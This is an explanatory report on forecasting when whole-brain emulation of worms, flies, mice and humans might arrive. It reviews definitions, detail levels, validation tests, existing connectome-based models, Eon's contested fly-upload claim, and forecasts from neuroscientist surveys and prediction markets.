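# Forecasting the date of whole-brain emulation when AI may accelerate its own research

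## What would count as emulating a brain?

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a working copy of a brain on a computer. Researchers would record the brain's activity while the animal is alive, map its cells and their connections after death, and write software that computes how signals travel through that map. A good enough copy would behave as the original would have. Nobody has fully achieved this for any animal, and estimates of when somebody will do it for a mouse or a human range from a few years to many decades. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about how fast science will advance, particularly if AI takes over much of the work. They also differ because people use "whole-brain emulation" to mean several different achievements, a confusion that is easier to clear up.

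### Neurons, synapses and spikes

Brains compute mainly with neurons, cells that signal electrically. A neuron gathers input along its branches, and when the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, it fires a spike, a pulse of about a millisecond that travels down a long fibre called the axon. The axon meets other neurons at synapses, which are usually narrow gaps. The spike releases a chemical into the gap that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses strengthen and weaken with experience (this is called plasticity), and the pattern of their strengths probably stores much of what an animal has learned. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them.

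### Simulation, emulation and uploading

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, took the word "emulation" from computing, where one machine can run another's programs by reproducing its low-level operations. In their usage, a simulation mimics outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causes that produce them. Their stricter definitions assume that the brain has a state x that changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) for input I, and that its output is g(x(t)). A second system simulates the brain if, given the same input and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same output within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, its states can be matched one to one with the brain's so that its own rule is also f.

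Requiring an emulation to match the original brain's behavior exactly is too strict. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences at the start grow until the copy and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom instead require the model's errors to stay smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the copy does is something the original might have done. So nobody can test a mouse emulation by checking whether it did exactly what the mouse did.

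An example from *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) shows why the internal causes matter. A language model trained on somebody's diary could write in the diarist's style and repeat the diarist's opinions, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the diarist's brain would recall the event, or find that it had no memory of it.

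Many neuroscientists use "simulation" more loosely, for any computer model of neurons, even one with guessed wiring. In that sense, a human-scale simulation already exists. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons) describes a 2024 run at Fudan University with 86 billion model neurons, whose connections the researchers extrapolated from an MRI scan rather than copied from any person's synapses. "Mind uploading" strictly means emulating one particular person, with that person's memories and character, though people often use the phrase for the whole field.

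Even specialists disagree about the minimum. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a web summary of the longer report, lists nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, a diversity of cell types, neurons modeled at least as simple spiking points, and time steps short enough to capture spikes. It does not list learning. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons sets a higher minimum that includes neurons with several electrical compartments, interacting chemical modulators, a virtual body, and connections that grow and disappear. A model whose synapses never change could therefore meet the summary's minimum but not Schons's. The long report defines "whole" as 90% of the neurons, while the summary defines it as 95% of neurons and of brain volume.

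### Recording, mapping, modelling

Emulating a brain requires recording its activity, mapping it, and modelling it. In any one animal, recording must come before mapping, because mapping destroys the brain. Researchers record activity in the living animal with electrodes or with engineered proteins that make active neurons glow under a microscope. Modellers use some of the recordings to set the model's parameters, such as how readily each neuron fires, and keep others back to check its predictions.

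To map a brain, technicians fix it chemically after death, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each one, usually in an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading. The third capability, modelling, turns the wiring map into a running simulation by using equations for each neuron and synapse, with parameters taken from the data.

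Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap divided the work differently, into scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and running the result. It did not require large-scale recording from living brains. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that researchers could infer the function of a neuron or synapse from its appearance, but listed this among their main uncertainties, and it remains one. Zanichelli and colleagues expect connectomes of ever larger brains to become feasible while recordings of single cells in those brains stay sparse, so researchers emulating a mouse brain would have to infer much of its physiology from its structure.

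A theory of how brains think may be largely unnecessary for emulating one. In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that a complete inventory of the brain's parts, plus the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, would be enough. People run old video games on emulators without knowing how the games were designed. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that builders need some understanding of function, if only to know which data to collect. If they are right, emulation could come well before neuroscience explains intelligence, so a forecaster should not treat that explanation as a prerequisite.

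### How much detail is enough?

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a simple spiking model, has one equation: τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I. Input current I raises the voltage V, which leaks back towards its resting value V_rest at a speed set by τ, and R is the membrane's resistance. When V reaches a threshold, the model registers a spike and resets. This takes 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the sodium and potassium currents behind a real spike, needs from a few hundred to well over a thousand. Other models include more detail, down to individual atoms.

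Sandberg and Bostrom arranged the possibilities in eleven levels. Levels 1 to 3 are coarser than single neurons, and level 11 is quantum mechanics. The levels in between, with the roadmap's rough estimates for running a human brain in real time, are these:

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking network | Firing of each neuron, changing state of synapses | 10¹⁸ |
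| 5. Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents and voltages within each cell | 10²² |
| 6. Metabolome | Also concentrations of metabolites and transmitters | 10²⁵ |
| 7. Proteome | Also protein concentrations and gene expression | 10²⁶ |
| 8–9. Protein complexes | Also their states and locations in the cell | 10²⁷ to 10³⁰ |
| 10. Single molecules | The position of every molecule | 10⁴³ |

The choice of level changes the forecast date. In the roadmap's supercomputer projection, moving from level 4 to level 5 pushed the first year of affordable hardware back from 2019 to 2033. The choice also changes what data researchers must collect. A level 7 model needs protein concentrations throughout each cell, and an ordinary electron micrograph shows very little about those.

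A brain can be emulated at one of the less detailed levels only if it has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that above some level, finer detail no longer affects the behaviour of interest. Digital computers have it. A program runs the same way whatever the exact currents in the transistors, so an emulator can work with bits and ignore electrons. Turbulent fluids lack it because small eddies keep altering large ones. Nobody knows whether brains have it, and if they don't, whole-brain emulation is infeasible. The roadmap cites an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's sensory decisions, which shows that small disturbances can grow. A level 4 model could still capture this kind of effect, since it includes every neuron. A stronger objection would be the discovery of a molecular event that steers behaviour and that no simpler description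 of the cell can capture.

An informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap put the necessary detail at levels 4 to 6. Two participants thought coarser models might do, and two suspected that early emulations would need elements of level 8 or 9. The poll recorded the opinions of invited enthusiasts and experts and should carry little weight, but no better answer has replaced it. Zanichelli and colleagues still consider it unresolved which biological details are necessary. They propose to settle the question in small animals by measuring everything and finding out what a model can leave out.

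### A ladder of milestones

Four animals serve as the usual rungs.

| Animal | Neurons | Volume (mm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | 0.002 |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | 0.04 |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 420–460 |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1–1.5 million |

The number of neurons in a brain is a poor guide to how hard it is to emulate. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, but the volume of tissue to image is about 10,000 times as large. Small nervous systems can also be hard to record. A crawling worm twists so much that the best recordings, Schons reports, come from immobilised worms and cover only about half of their neurons.

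Size is only one part of a milestone. At each size an emulation can be frozen or able to learn, and it can be generic, with data from many animals and typical of the species, or individual, copying one animal. For the mouse that gives four targets:

| | Generic | Individual |
|---|---|---|
| **Frozen** | Acts like a typical mouse for a while, learns nothing | Has one mouse's memories as they stood at death, adds none |
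| **Learning** | Acts like a typical mouse and picks up new habits | Has one mouse's memories and goes on learning |

Sandberg and Bostrom name some of these. Their "functional" emulation produces basic activity of the right kind, such as a sleeping or waking state. A "species generic" emulation shows the species' full range of behaviour and its full capacity to learn, so a frozen mouse does not qualify. An "individual" emulation resembles its original more than it resembles any other brain and keeps most of the original's memories and skills.

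A newspaper might report two different achievements as "mouse brain uploaded". The first is a frozen emulation of a generic mouse. A team could build it from the wiring of one animal, recordings of different regions from a hundred others, and typical synapse strengths for each pair of cell types. A tracing mistake in one neuron would matter little as long as the circuit stayed typical. The second is an emulation that remembers a maze one particular mouse learned last month. Averages from other animals can't supply that memory, because it consists of whatever makes this mouse's brain differ from the average. The team would have to estimate the strengths of individual synapses from a single dead brain, and errors that would matter little in a generic emulation could erase the memory.

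These targets deserve separate forecasts, but their dates are related. A team able to copy one trained mouse could presumably also produce a typical one, and switching off plasticity turns a learning model into a frozen one. The probability that someone achieves the harder target by a given year therefore cannot exceed the probability for the easier one, and it could be far lower.

### How to tell whether a mouse emulation works

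The obvious test is to predict neural activity that the builders never saw. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose a pass mark. Researchers show the same stimuli to several animals and to the model, then use a chosen measure to compute the distance between the responses of each pair of animals, and between those of the model and each animal. The model passes if a statistical test detects no difference between the two groups of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger. A model of a mouse brain may therefore differ from a mouse by as much as mice differ from one another. The paper applies the same standard to behaviour.

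This is a sensible bar for a generic emulation, but it has two weaknesses. If the test uses only a handful of noisy recordings, a model can pass easily because differences are usually hard to detect in weak data. Models can also approach the bar without being emulations. Feather and colleagues report that some models of mouse visual cortex already reach nearly 90% of the consistency between animals, even though they are artificial networks that don't copy any mouse's wiring. The test should therefore include interventions, such as silencing a chosen group of neurons in live mice and the matching group in the model, then comparing what follows. There is no particular reason to expect a model that has only learned the statistics of normal activity to get this right.

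Testing an emulation's behaviour requires giving it a virtual body and putting it in situations absent from the data used to fit it, such as a new arena, a shadow overhead or an unfamiliar mouse. A model that cannot learn and represents no particular mouse could still pass tests of neural activity, responses to interventions and a few minutes of behaviour.

The natural test for an emulation that learns is to give it a new task and compare the number of trials it needs, and how much it retains the next day, with the variation among real mice. Computing speed affects whether this test is practical. At 1/120 of natural speed, the pace of the Fudan run, simulating one week of mouse life would take more than two years.

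An emulation of a particular individual should also show that it has retained what that individual learned. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest training an animal before the scan and checking whether the trained response survives. A strict version could teach a mouse twenty odours, with a coin toss deciding whether each one signals a reward. The team would then scan the mouse's brain without telling the modellers the results of the tosses. An emulation of a generic mouse would match about ten of the twenty tosses on average, and would match fifteen or more only about 2% of the time. A smaller trial could come much sooner. One group at the meeting described in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) proposed to find the simplest set of neurons that holds a memory, upload it, and verify that the memory transferred.

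### Why AI bears on the date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work, although forecasters draw the line in different places. In automated AI research, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, with little or no human work. If it succeeds, very capable AI could arrive sooner than projections based on human-paced research suggest. Both matter for brain emulation because much of the work is intellectual and few people do it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide pursue brain emulation directly, so even a few thousand AI systems working as competent researchers would multiply the field's labour. Narrower AI already helps. They cite a preprint reporting that one system, PATHFINDER, raised proofreading throughput 84-fold on high-quality images. Extra AI labour would not speed up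 breeding, training and recording live animals in the same way, because a mouse takes just as long to learn a maze whoever runs the experiment.

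## What can today's models of worm, fly and mouse brains do?

Researchers can run models of the worm and fly nervous systems and the mouse cortex, but none emulates the animal. The fly models come closest. They use a wiring map and very simple neurons to reproduce a feeding response and several reflexes, but they can't make a fly walk. Each model lacks something different, and these gaps matter more for a forecast than the number of neurons in the model.

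### The worm, forty years after its map

*C. elegans* is the obvious place to start because it has only 302 neurons. In 1986 John White, of Sydney Brenner's research group, combined data from five worms to produce a nearly complete map of the connections between neurons. According to a 2025 Asterisk essay, whose author is trying to simulate the worm, a team at Hiroshima University released a model of the worm's motor circuits in 2004 that reacted to a poke on the head. The team knew the wiring but not the electrical properties of the connections, so they used machine learning to find values that made the simulated worm react like a real one. Many sets of values might pass such a test, and a model that passes it may not reproduce the worm's response to anything other than a poke.

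OpenWorm, a volunteer project that took shape in 2010 and 2011, aimed to build a complete, realistic and open-source simulation of a worm. Its members worked largely with data from dead animals. David Dalrymple, then at MIT, planned to study living worms instead, using light to switch neurons on and off thousands of times and recording how the rest responded. In 2011 he wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. He abandoned the project in 2012. OpenWorm still exists, but one essay finds no substantial progress towards a scientific whole-brain simulation over the past ten years.

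The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published a more recent attempt, BAAIWorm, in 2024. It connects model neurons with realistic shapes to a simulated body in simulated surroundings. The resulting worm zigzags towards an attractive target much as real worms do, though this is one of many behaviours real worms have. According to the Asterisk essay, modern worm simulations in general still rely heavily on assumptions, though the integrative ones are designed to need fewer.

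The essay attributes the long delay to missing data. A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how strong each synapse is, how much charge a cell's membrane stores, or what voltage makes the cell fire. For decades researchers could measure these properties only by patch clamping, placing an electrode on each cell by hand, for about three neurons at once. Faster microscopes and brighter activity-sensing proteins now let researchers watch activity throughout the worm's brain. The essay proposes recording thousands of worms and having software infer every neuron's parameters from the recordings. The plan is plausible but has not yet been carried out.

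### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Philip Shiu and colleagues took a much simpler approach to the fly in a 2024 *Nature* paper. They started from the first complete connectome of an adult fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and gave every neuron the same electrical properties. As Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the strength of each connection is its number of synapses times a single constant, which the team found by trial and error. The model treats each neuron as excitatory or inhibitory based on its transmitter, which software predicted from the microscope images.

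Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, a single-author preprint that reuses the model, gives the equations of its leaky integrate-and-fire neurons:

τₘ dv/dt = v₀ − v + g  and  τₛ dg/dt = −g

A neuron's voltage v rests at v₀, −52 millivolts, and the neuron fires when v reaches the threshold of −45. The input from synapses, g, fades with a time constant τₛ of 5 milliseconds, and the membrane time constant τₘ is 20 milliseconds. After a short delay, a spike from an excitatory neuron adds w × n to the g of each target, where n is the number of synapses between the two cells. A spike from an inhibitory neuron subtracts that amount. With w at 0.275 millivolts, one of the values Muñoz Arias uses, these equations imply that a resting neuron fires only if spikes reach it through about 160 excitatory synapses at once.

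The model takes its wiring from measurements and the signs of its connections from software predictions, and almost everything else in it is an assumption. It omits plasticity, gap junctions (direct electrical contacts between neurons), and the chemical modulators that change a brain's state.

For the feeding test, the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons. The activity spread to MN9, a motor neuron that extends the proboscis, as it does in a real fly that tastes sugar. This result is easy to reproduce. When Muñoz Arias drove the sugar neurons at 100 spikes per second, MN9 fired at 66.5 spikes per second, compared with 67.0 in the published model. For the grooming test, the researchers activated touch-sensitive neurons of the antennae, which activated the neurons that trigger antennal cleaning.

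It is impressive that such a crude model finds the right pathways among 140,000 neurons. But these tests show which cells respond to an artificial stimulus, which is far less than reproducing the activity of a living brain over time. The results also depend somewhat on tuning. Muñoz Arias set w for two newer connectomes to the largest value that kept the sugar response selective, which was 0.275 millivolts for one and 0.18 for the other. Even with this tuning, MN9 responded about half as strongly with one of these connectomes as in the original model.

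### Eon's "uploaded" fly

On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco startup Eon Systems, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. A video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean dust off its antennae, and eating. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), Andregg called it "a real uploaded animal". Two days later the company published a more careful account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which describes a system assembled mainly from other groups' published work.

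The system runs in a loop. Contact with virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model, and the model runs for 15 milliseconds. Eon's software then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body, and turns it into commands such as "forward", "left" or "groom". Control programs in the virtual body carry out the command for another 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

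| Part of the demonstration | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Selecting an action | Shiu's model, with wiring from the connectome |
| Vision | A published model of the fly's visual system, with little effect on behaviour |
| Turning neural activity into commands | Links that Eon set by hand |
| Moving the legs | Slightly modified controllers from NeuroMechFly, a published virtual fly, trained to imitate real walking |
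| The body | NeuroMechFly, with 87 joints and a shape taken from an X-ray scan |

The connectome therefore helped determine when the fly walked, turned, groomed or ate, but not how it made those movements. In a real fly, roughly 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord, turn commands into leg movements. Zeleznikow-Johnston, in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026), points out that Eon simulated none of them. He argues that a three-line script that triggers grooming on dust, feeding on sugar and walking otherwise would have produced much the same video. Eon could have answered this by showing that the fly no longer behaved normally when its wiring was scrambled, but it published no such comparison.

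Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* makes the related objection that a body with built-in balance and gait hides the brain model's errors, because it can turn even a noisy, badly timed signal into a neat step. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, wants developers to compare activity inside the model with activity in real flies. One possible test is whether the model's compass neurons track the fly's heading.

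In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's connectome to a virtual fly body. They used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to fit an artificial network between the worm's neurons and the fly's legs, and the resulting creature walked. This doesn't directly refute Eon, whose technical post describes links set by hand rather than trained, although The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that the company used reinforcement learning too. The team also didn't run a version with random wiring, which one of the paper's reviewers requested. Still, the experiment shows that realistic walking isn't good evidence that the right brain is controlling the body.

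Andregg also credited the fly with "91% behavior accuracy". Such a figure is meaningless without a list of behaviours, a set of real flies for comparison and a rule for scoring a match. Eon's technical post supplies none of these, which Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, criticised in The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026). Bates also pointed out that the simulated fly does not fly. The company's announcement, as it appears in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, says the earlier brain model, which had no body, predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. Wright's *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?* instead reports 95% as the match between the firing of virtual and real neurons. The 91% may also come from tests of the earlier model. Forecasters should give it no weight until Eon defines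 it.

Eon concedes in its technical post that the model has few senses and a handful of behaviours, that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, and that the demonstration does not prove structure alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour. It calls the visual activity "decorative". Andregg acknowledges that the fly cannot form long-term memories. Shiu, who now heads engineering at Eon, told The Transmitter that it is "not a full blown copy of a fly". Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation, an adviser to Eon, says in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that he had advised against claiming an upload without very good evidence. Andregg told The Verge that he stood by the claim and that uploading comes in "different levels".

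Outsiders can't check much of this. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon released code for the brain model, which was already public, but not for the new link between brain and body. As of late 2026, the company does not appear to have published a scientific paper on the demonstration. It is best described as a fixed, generic and very partial model of a fly brain controlling a walking system built by others.

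### What the wiring does without help

Two newer connectomes, one from a female fly and one from a male, include the nerve cord as well as the brain. This allows a fairer test because the model's own motor neurons can now drive the legs. Muñoz Arias ran both connectomes, each with about 160,000 neurons, in simulated bodies, labelled every component that did not come from the wiring, and repeated the tests with shuffled networks.

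The wiring alone did several things well. Sugar on the mouthparts made the proboscis extend in all ten runs. When Muñoz Arias pushed a leg joint, the leg's sensors activated motor neurons that resisted the push. This reflex still worked in 39 of 40 setups that replaced the muscles with various motors, springs and artificial muscles. In the male, an expanding dark disc triggered the neurons that signal take-off.

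But neither fly could stand. The body stayed as low as a limp one, and with all six legs on the ground it tipped over instead of walking. In free flight it rolled or pitched past 45 degrees within a quarter of a second. It stayed in the air only with a separately trained flight controller, which the connectome could steer.

Some of the failures depended on the neuron model. With spiking neurons, the leg circuits produced a stepping rhythm in at most 5% of 4,320 runs. The same wiring did produce rhythms when Muñoz Arias switched to equations that track each neuron's average firing rate and gave them a smooth command from the brain. So the neuron model matters for walking, although Andregg had argued that the fly's behaviour shows how much the architecture captures "rather than the neuron model". Muñoz Arias suggests that coordination could be missing because synapse counts fail to capture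 synapse strengths, because the model lacks modulators and gap junctions, or because the virtual body moves unlike a fly's.

MN9 stopped firing when Muñoz Arias rewired the whole network at random, and nearly stopped when each neuron kept its partners but the synapse counts were shuffled among them. It kept firing when neurons swapped partners only within the same cell type. A model of feeding therefore needs the right numbers of synapses between the right types of cell, but not the exact partners within each type. That is encouraging for a generic emulation, but the experiments didn't test whether a model can copy an individual's memories.

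Even a comparison with shuffled wiring can make a whole-brain model look necessary for a behaviour when the model contributes only one number to it. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick and colleagues (2026) ran the female's map with Shiu's published parameters, without fitting any. Their virtual fly found food by smell, and flies with shuffled wiring did not. Muñoz Arias rebuilt the setup and traced the navigation to a hand-written rule that slowed the legs on the side with more odour. The network supplied this rule with one number, a measure of how attractive the smell was. With that number fixed, the intact network reached 23.5 of 32 food sources on average and a shuffled one reached 22.9. The rebuild scored lower than the original and missed the accuracy target that Muñoz Arias had set in advance, so the result is not conclusive.

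A model built from the fly connectome can be trained to walk. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring fixed and trained almost everything else, including a set of properties for each neuron and the networks that connect the brain to the senses and muscles. In the fastest turns, the model's heading was off by 8.3 degrees, compared with 13.6 for a network with rewired connections and 13.9 for a standard artificial network. The fly's wiring evidently makes walking easier to learn. But Jin and colleagues treat the transmitter glutamate as excitatory, whereas Muñoz Arias treats it as inhibitory, and they can't both be right about most of the neurons that use it. A trained model can apparently walk under either assumption, so its success is weak evidence that its parts work like a fly's.

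### A mouse cortex without a mouse's wiring

The largest of these models has the opposite weakness. In November 2025 the Allen Institute, a neuroscience organisation in Seattle, and its Japanese partners announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. It has nearly 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. Each neuron has a branching shape divided into many compartments, and the simulation tracks the voltage and ion flows in each one. This is roughly level 5 on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, a step more detailed than the fly models.

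The mouse cortex simulation has about 500 times as many synapses as Shiu's model of the fly brain, but they aren't copied from a real mouse, because nobody has mapped the synapses of a whole mouse cortex. The team built the network from two Allen Institute databases, one of cell types and one of connections. The connection database traces bundles of axons between regions, so it shows how strongly one region projects to another but not which neurons connect to each other. Software had to fill in those individual connections. The result is a simulation of a typical mouse cortex, so it can't contain anything a particular mouse had learned.

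The model also leaves out most of the brain. It includes roughly one in seven of a mouse's neurons and lacks the brainstem and other structures that a mouse needs to move, eat or sleep. The announcement shows the cortex in a resting state and reports no body, behaviour or comparison with activity recorded from living mice. The team presents the run as a technical milestone, and Tadashi Yamazaki, one of its leaders, calls it "only the first step". The run demonstrates that a supercomputer can simulate millions of detailed neurons. It does not show whether these neurons behave like a mouse's cortex, and adding more would not settle that question.

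### The argument from the worm

Pessimists about emulation often point out that researchers have had a map of the worm's 302 neurons for forty years and still have no working copy. They argue that a map of 70 million neurons might not lead to a working copy soon either. When Eon's claim appeared, a commenter on Zeleznikow-Johnston's essay called the parallel with claims made about the worm twelve years earlier "depressing".

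The usual reply is that the worm is a bad example because its twisting makes its brain activity unusually hard to record. Researchers can hold a fly in place under a microscope while it walks or grooms. If work on the worm stalled for lack of recordings, work on animals that are easier to record could go faster.

This is partly true, but it helps the optimist less than it seems to. The Asterisk essay attributes the problem to a general lack of data about how neurons work, not to the worm's wriggling. The fly models lack the same kind of data, and they stall at coordinated walking even though the fly is easier to record. Mice are harder to record because, according to the essay, light microscopes can image only about 750 microns into living tissue, which is enough for a worm or a fly but leaves most of a mouse's brain out of view.

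A second commenter on the same essay replied that in a brain of a few hundred neurons, each cell does a specialised job and a model must get every one right, while in larger brains cells become more interchangeable and errors tend to cancel out. The fly's tolerance for swapped partners within a cell type fits this idea. But errors cancel out only if they are independent. If a model omits a chemical signal that affects every neuron, the resulting errors will be correlated, and having more neurons won't remove them. Mineault also cautions against extrapolating from flies to mice, because fly brains are very similar from one animal to the next and their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas much of what a mammal's cortex does comes from learning.

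A forecaster should therefore treat the map and the functional model as separate achievements and allow time between them, though how much is far less certain. The forty years the worm has taken so far are a poor estimate, because for most of that period few people were working on the problem and the tools for recording the worm's neurons did not exist. The fly is no better as a guide, because its complete brain map dates only from October 2024. Neither animal has been faithfully emulated yet, so each gives only a minimum for the gap, which can't be measured until one of them is.

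## What dates have neuroscientists, forecasters and developers given?

Published dates for the first emulation of a human brain range from the late 2040s to about 2125, and those for a mouse brain from 2028 to about 2065. Nearly all are personal judgements, and they refer to different achievements.

In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) asked 312 neuroscientists for dates. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, pools predictions from 173 users in *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) and also has several questions about the worm. Schons gave dates for a fly or fish, a mouse and a human in his January 2026 essay. Eon, the company behind the virtual fly, plans to emulate a mouse brain by 2028, according to The Decoder. Six MIT researchers discuss emulation in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness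 be uploaded to a machine?*, but none gives a date, so the table gives the article's estimate for mapping a mouse brain instead.

| Source | When | Milestone | Date | Spread | AI acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | Aug–Oct 2024 | Worm | 2045 | 2035 (10%) to 2055 (90%) | No instruction mentioned |
| | | Mouse | 2065 | 2045 to 2095 | |
| | | Human | 2125 | 2075 to 2200 | |
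| Metaculus | Nov 2025 | Human, in full | Nov 2073 | Middle half: 2042 to 2207 | Left to each forecaster |
| Metaculus | Oct 2025 | Worm, to experts' satisfaction | 33% before 2030 | | Left to each forecaster |
| Metaculus | Aug 2026 | Worm model, 90% accurate behaviour | 2050 | | Left to each forecaster |
| Schons | Jan 2026 | Fly or larval fish | 2029–2034 | | Considered, largely discounted |
| | | Mouse | 2030s | Up to 10 years later | |
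| | | Human | Late 2040s | 20 to 50 years later | |
| Eon, in The Decoder | Mar 2026 | Mouse | By about March 2028 | None | Not stated |
| McGovern Institute | Undated | Map of a mouse brain only | 10 to 15 more years | | Not stated |

### A survey of neuroscientists

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues emailed people who had published on the physical basis of memory and people with abstracts at recent meetings of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. About 12% of the first group (33 people) and 7% of the second (279 people) responded, so the results mostly reflect the COSYNE group. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which makes it less likely that emulation enthusiasts responded in large numbers. The questions about dates came near the end, and only 230 people finished every required question, so the median dates may not reflect all 312 respondents.

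Respondents gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that there "will have existed a whole brain emulation" of at least one worm, one mouse and one human. The researchers defined an emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causal structure so closely that nobody could tell their behaviour apart. Taken literally, this demanding definition requires an emulation of a particular individual that can learn, since a copy that never learned anything would soon behave noticeably differently from the original.

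The answer options make the date for human brain emulation look more precise than it is. Respondents picked from a list of years that went up by decades to 2095 and then jumped to 2125, 2150, 2200 and "never", so a median of 2125 means somewhere between about 2110 and 2137. The ranges in the table show how uncertain the typical respondent was, not how much respondents disagreed with one another. The typical respondent was 90% confident of a worm emulation by 2055, which seems bold because researchers have had the worm's wiring map for forty years and still have no working emulation.

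The answers are also somewhat inconsistent. Another question asked respondents how likely it was that someone could, even in theory, use a complete structural map of an animal's brain and recordings from the same animal's cells to build an emulation that reproduced its long-term memory behaviour. The median answer was 62%, falling to 40% if the recordings came only from other animals. Yet the median respondent was 90% confident that a human emulation would exist by 2200. Medians from separate questions can come from different people, and future researchers might have better data than the question allowed. Still, many respondents probably pictured something looser than a faithful copy when they chose their dates. Some commented that the term "emulation" was ambiguous.

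Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues don't report telling respondents to assume that AI would speed up progress or to ignore that possibility. The medians therefore reflect whatever each respondent believed about AI in the autumn of 2024.

### Forecasting websites

As of November 2025, Metaculus users' median forecast for the first full human emulation was November 2073, though another copy of the forecast gives March 2073. The middle half of the combined forecast runs from January 2042 to 2207, so the users give a 25% chance of a human emulation before 2042. The typical neuroscientist in the survey gave a 10% chance by 2075. The two groups differ far more about the next few decades than they do in their median dates.

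Part of the disagreement could come from different definitions of success. Metaculus has a related question about whether emulation will be the first route to human-level digital intelligence, for which it requires a "viable (functioning, lasting, sane, etc.)" emulated human based on direct simulation of the connectome. The emulated human must have a working mind but doesn't need a particular person's memories. Forecasters who apply the same standard to the 2073 question are predicting something easier than the emulation described in the survey.

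The worm forecasts are harder to reconcile. On Metaculus' *Before 2030, will C. elegans be uploaded to the satisfaction of top computational neuroscientists?* (2020), 115 forecasters gave a 33% chance in October 2025, up from 30% a year earlier. A 2023 Metaculus question asked whether, if a dedicated research organisation received funding by 2025, a model would exist before 2031 that could predict what every neuron in the worm does when one of them is stimulated. Sixteen forecasters gave this a 25% chance. The two numbers are roughly compatible, but both seem high compared with the survey, whose median respondent gave the worm only a 10% chance by 2035.

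A third question is when a digital model will reproduce the worm's full range of behaviour with at least 90% accuracy. In two copies from October 2025, when only ten people had made forecasts, the medians were 2059 and 2063. By August 2026 there were fourteen forecasters, and the median was 2050. The median deserves little weight because it shifted by about a decade when only a few people joined.

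The lower quartile for the worm model in the October 2025 forecasts was 2044, but the lower quartile for a full human emulation was January 2042. Oddly, the two forecasts together make a human emulation by 2042 more likely than a worm model that gets the worm's behaviour 90% right by then. This is probably because different people answered the two questions and nobody checked one against the other. Another possible explanation is that a very capable AI would go straight for the human brain and nobody would bother to document everything a worm does. That seems less likely, because a team that could handle 86 billion neurons would surely want to test its methods on 302 first, and the test would take little effort.

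In Manifold's market *Will a human brain (mind) be successfully uploaded into a computer before 2075*, fifteen traders betting play money put the chance at 74%. The upload must preserve a specific person's memories, personality and sense of self. Metaculus users give only about a 50% chance to any full human emulation by late 2073. The harder achievement can't be more likely than the easier one over nearly the same period, so at least one group is wrong. Traders in another Manifold market give a 10% chance that a technology for preserving memory and personality will exist before 2040, with criteria that include capturing at least 90% of the brain's synapses. These markets are too small to settle anything, but they show how much the estimates depend on who takes part.

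### Schons's dates and their condition

Schons expects an accurate, well-validated emulation of a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish within three to eight years of January 2026. He thinks it would cost about $100 million, to pay for an industrial operation that records and maps many small brains at once. He bases his forecast on dozens of conversations with experts and on guesses informed by technological trends, whereas Sandberg has built a model that derives a date from separate technical requirements.

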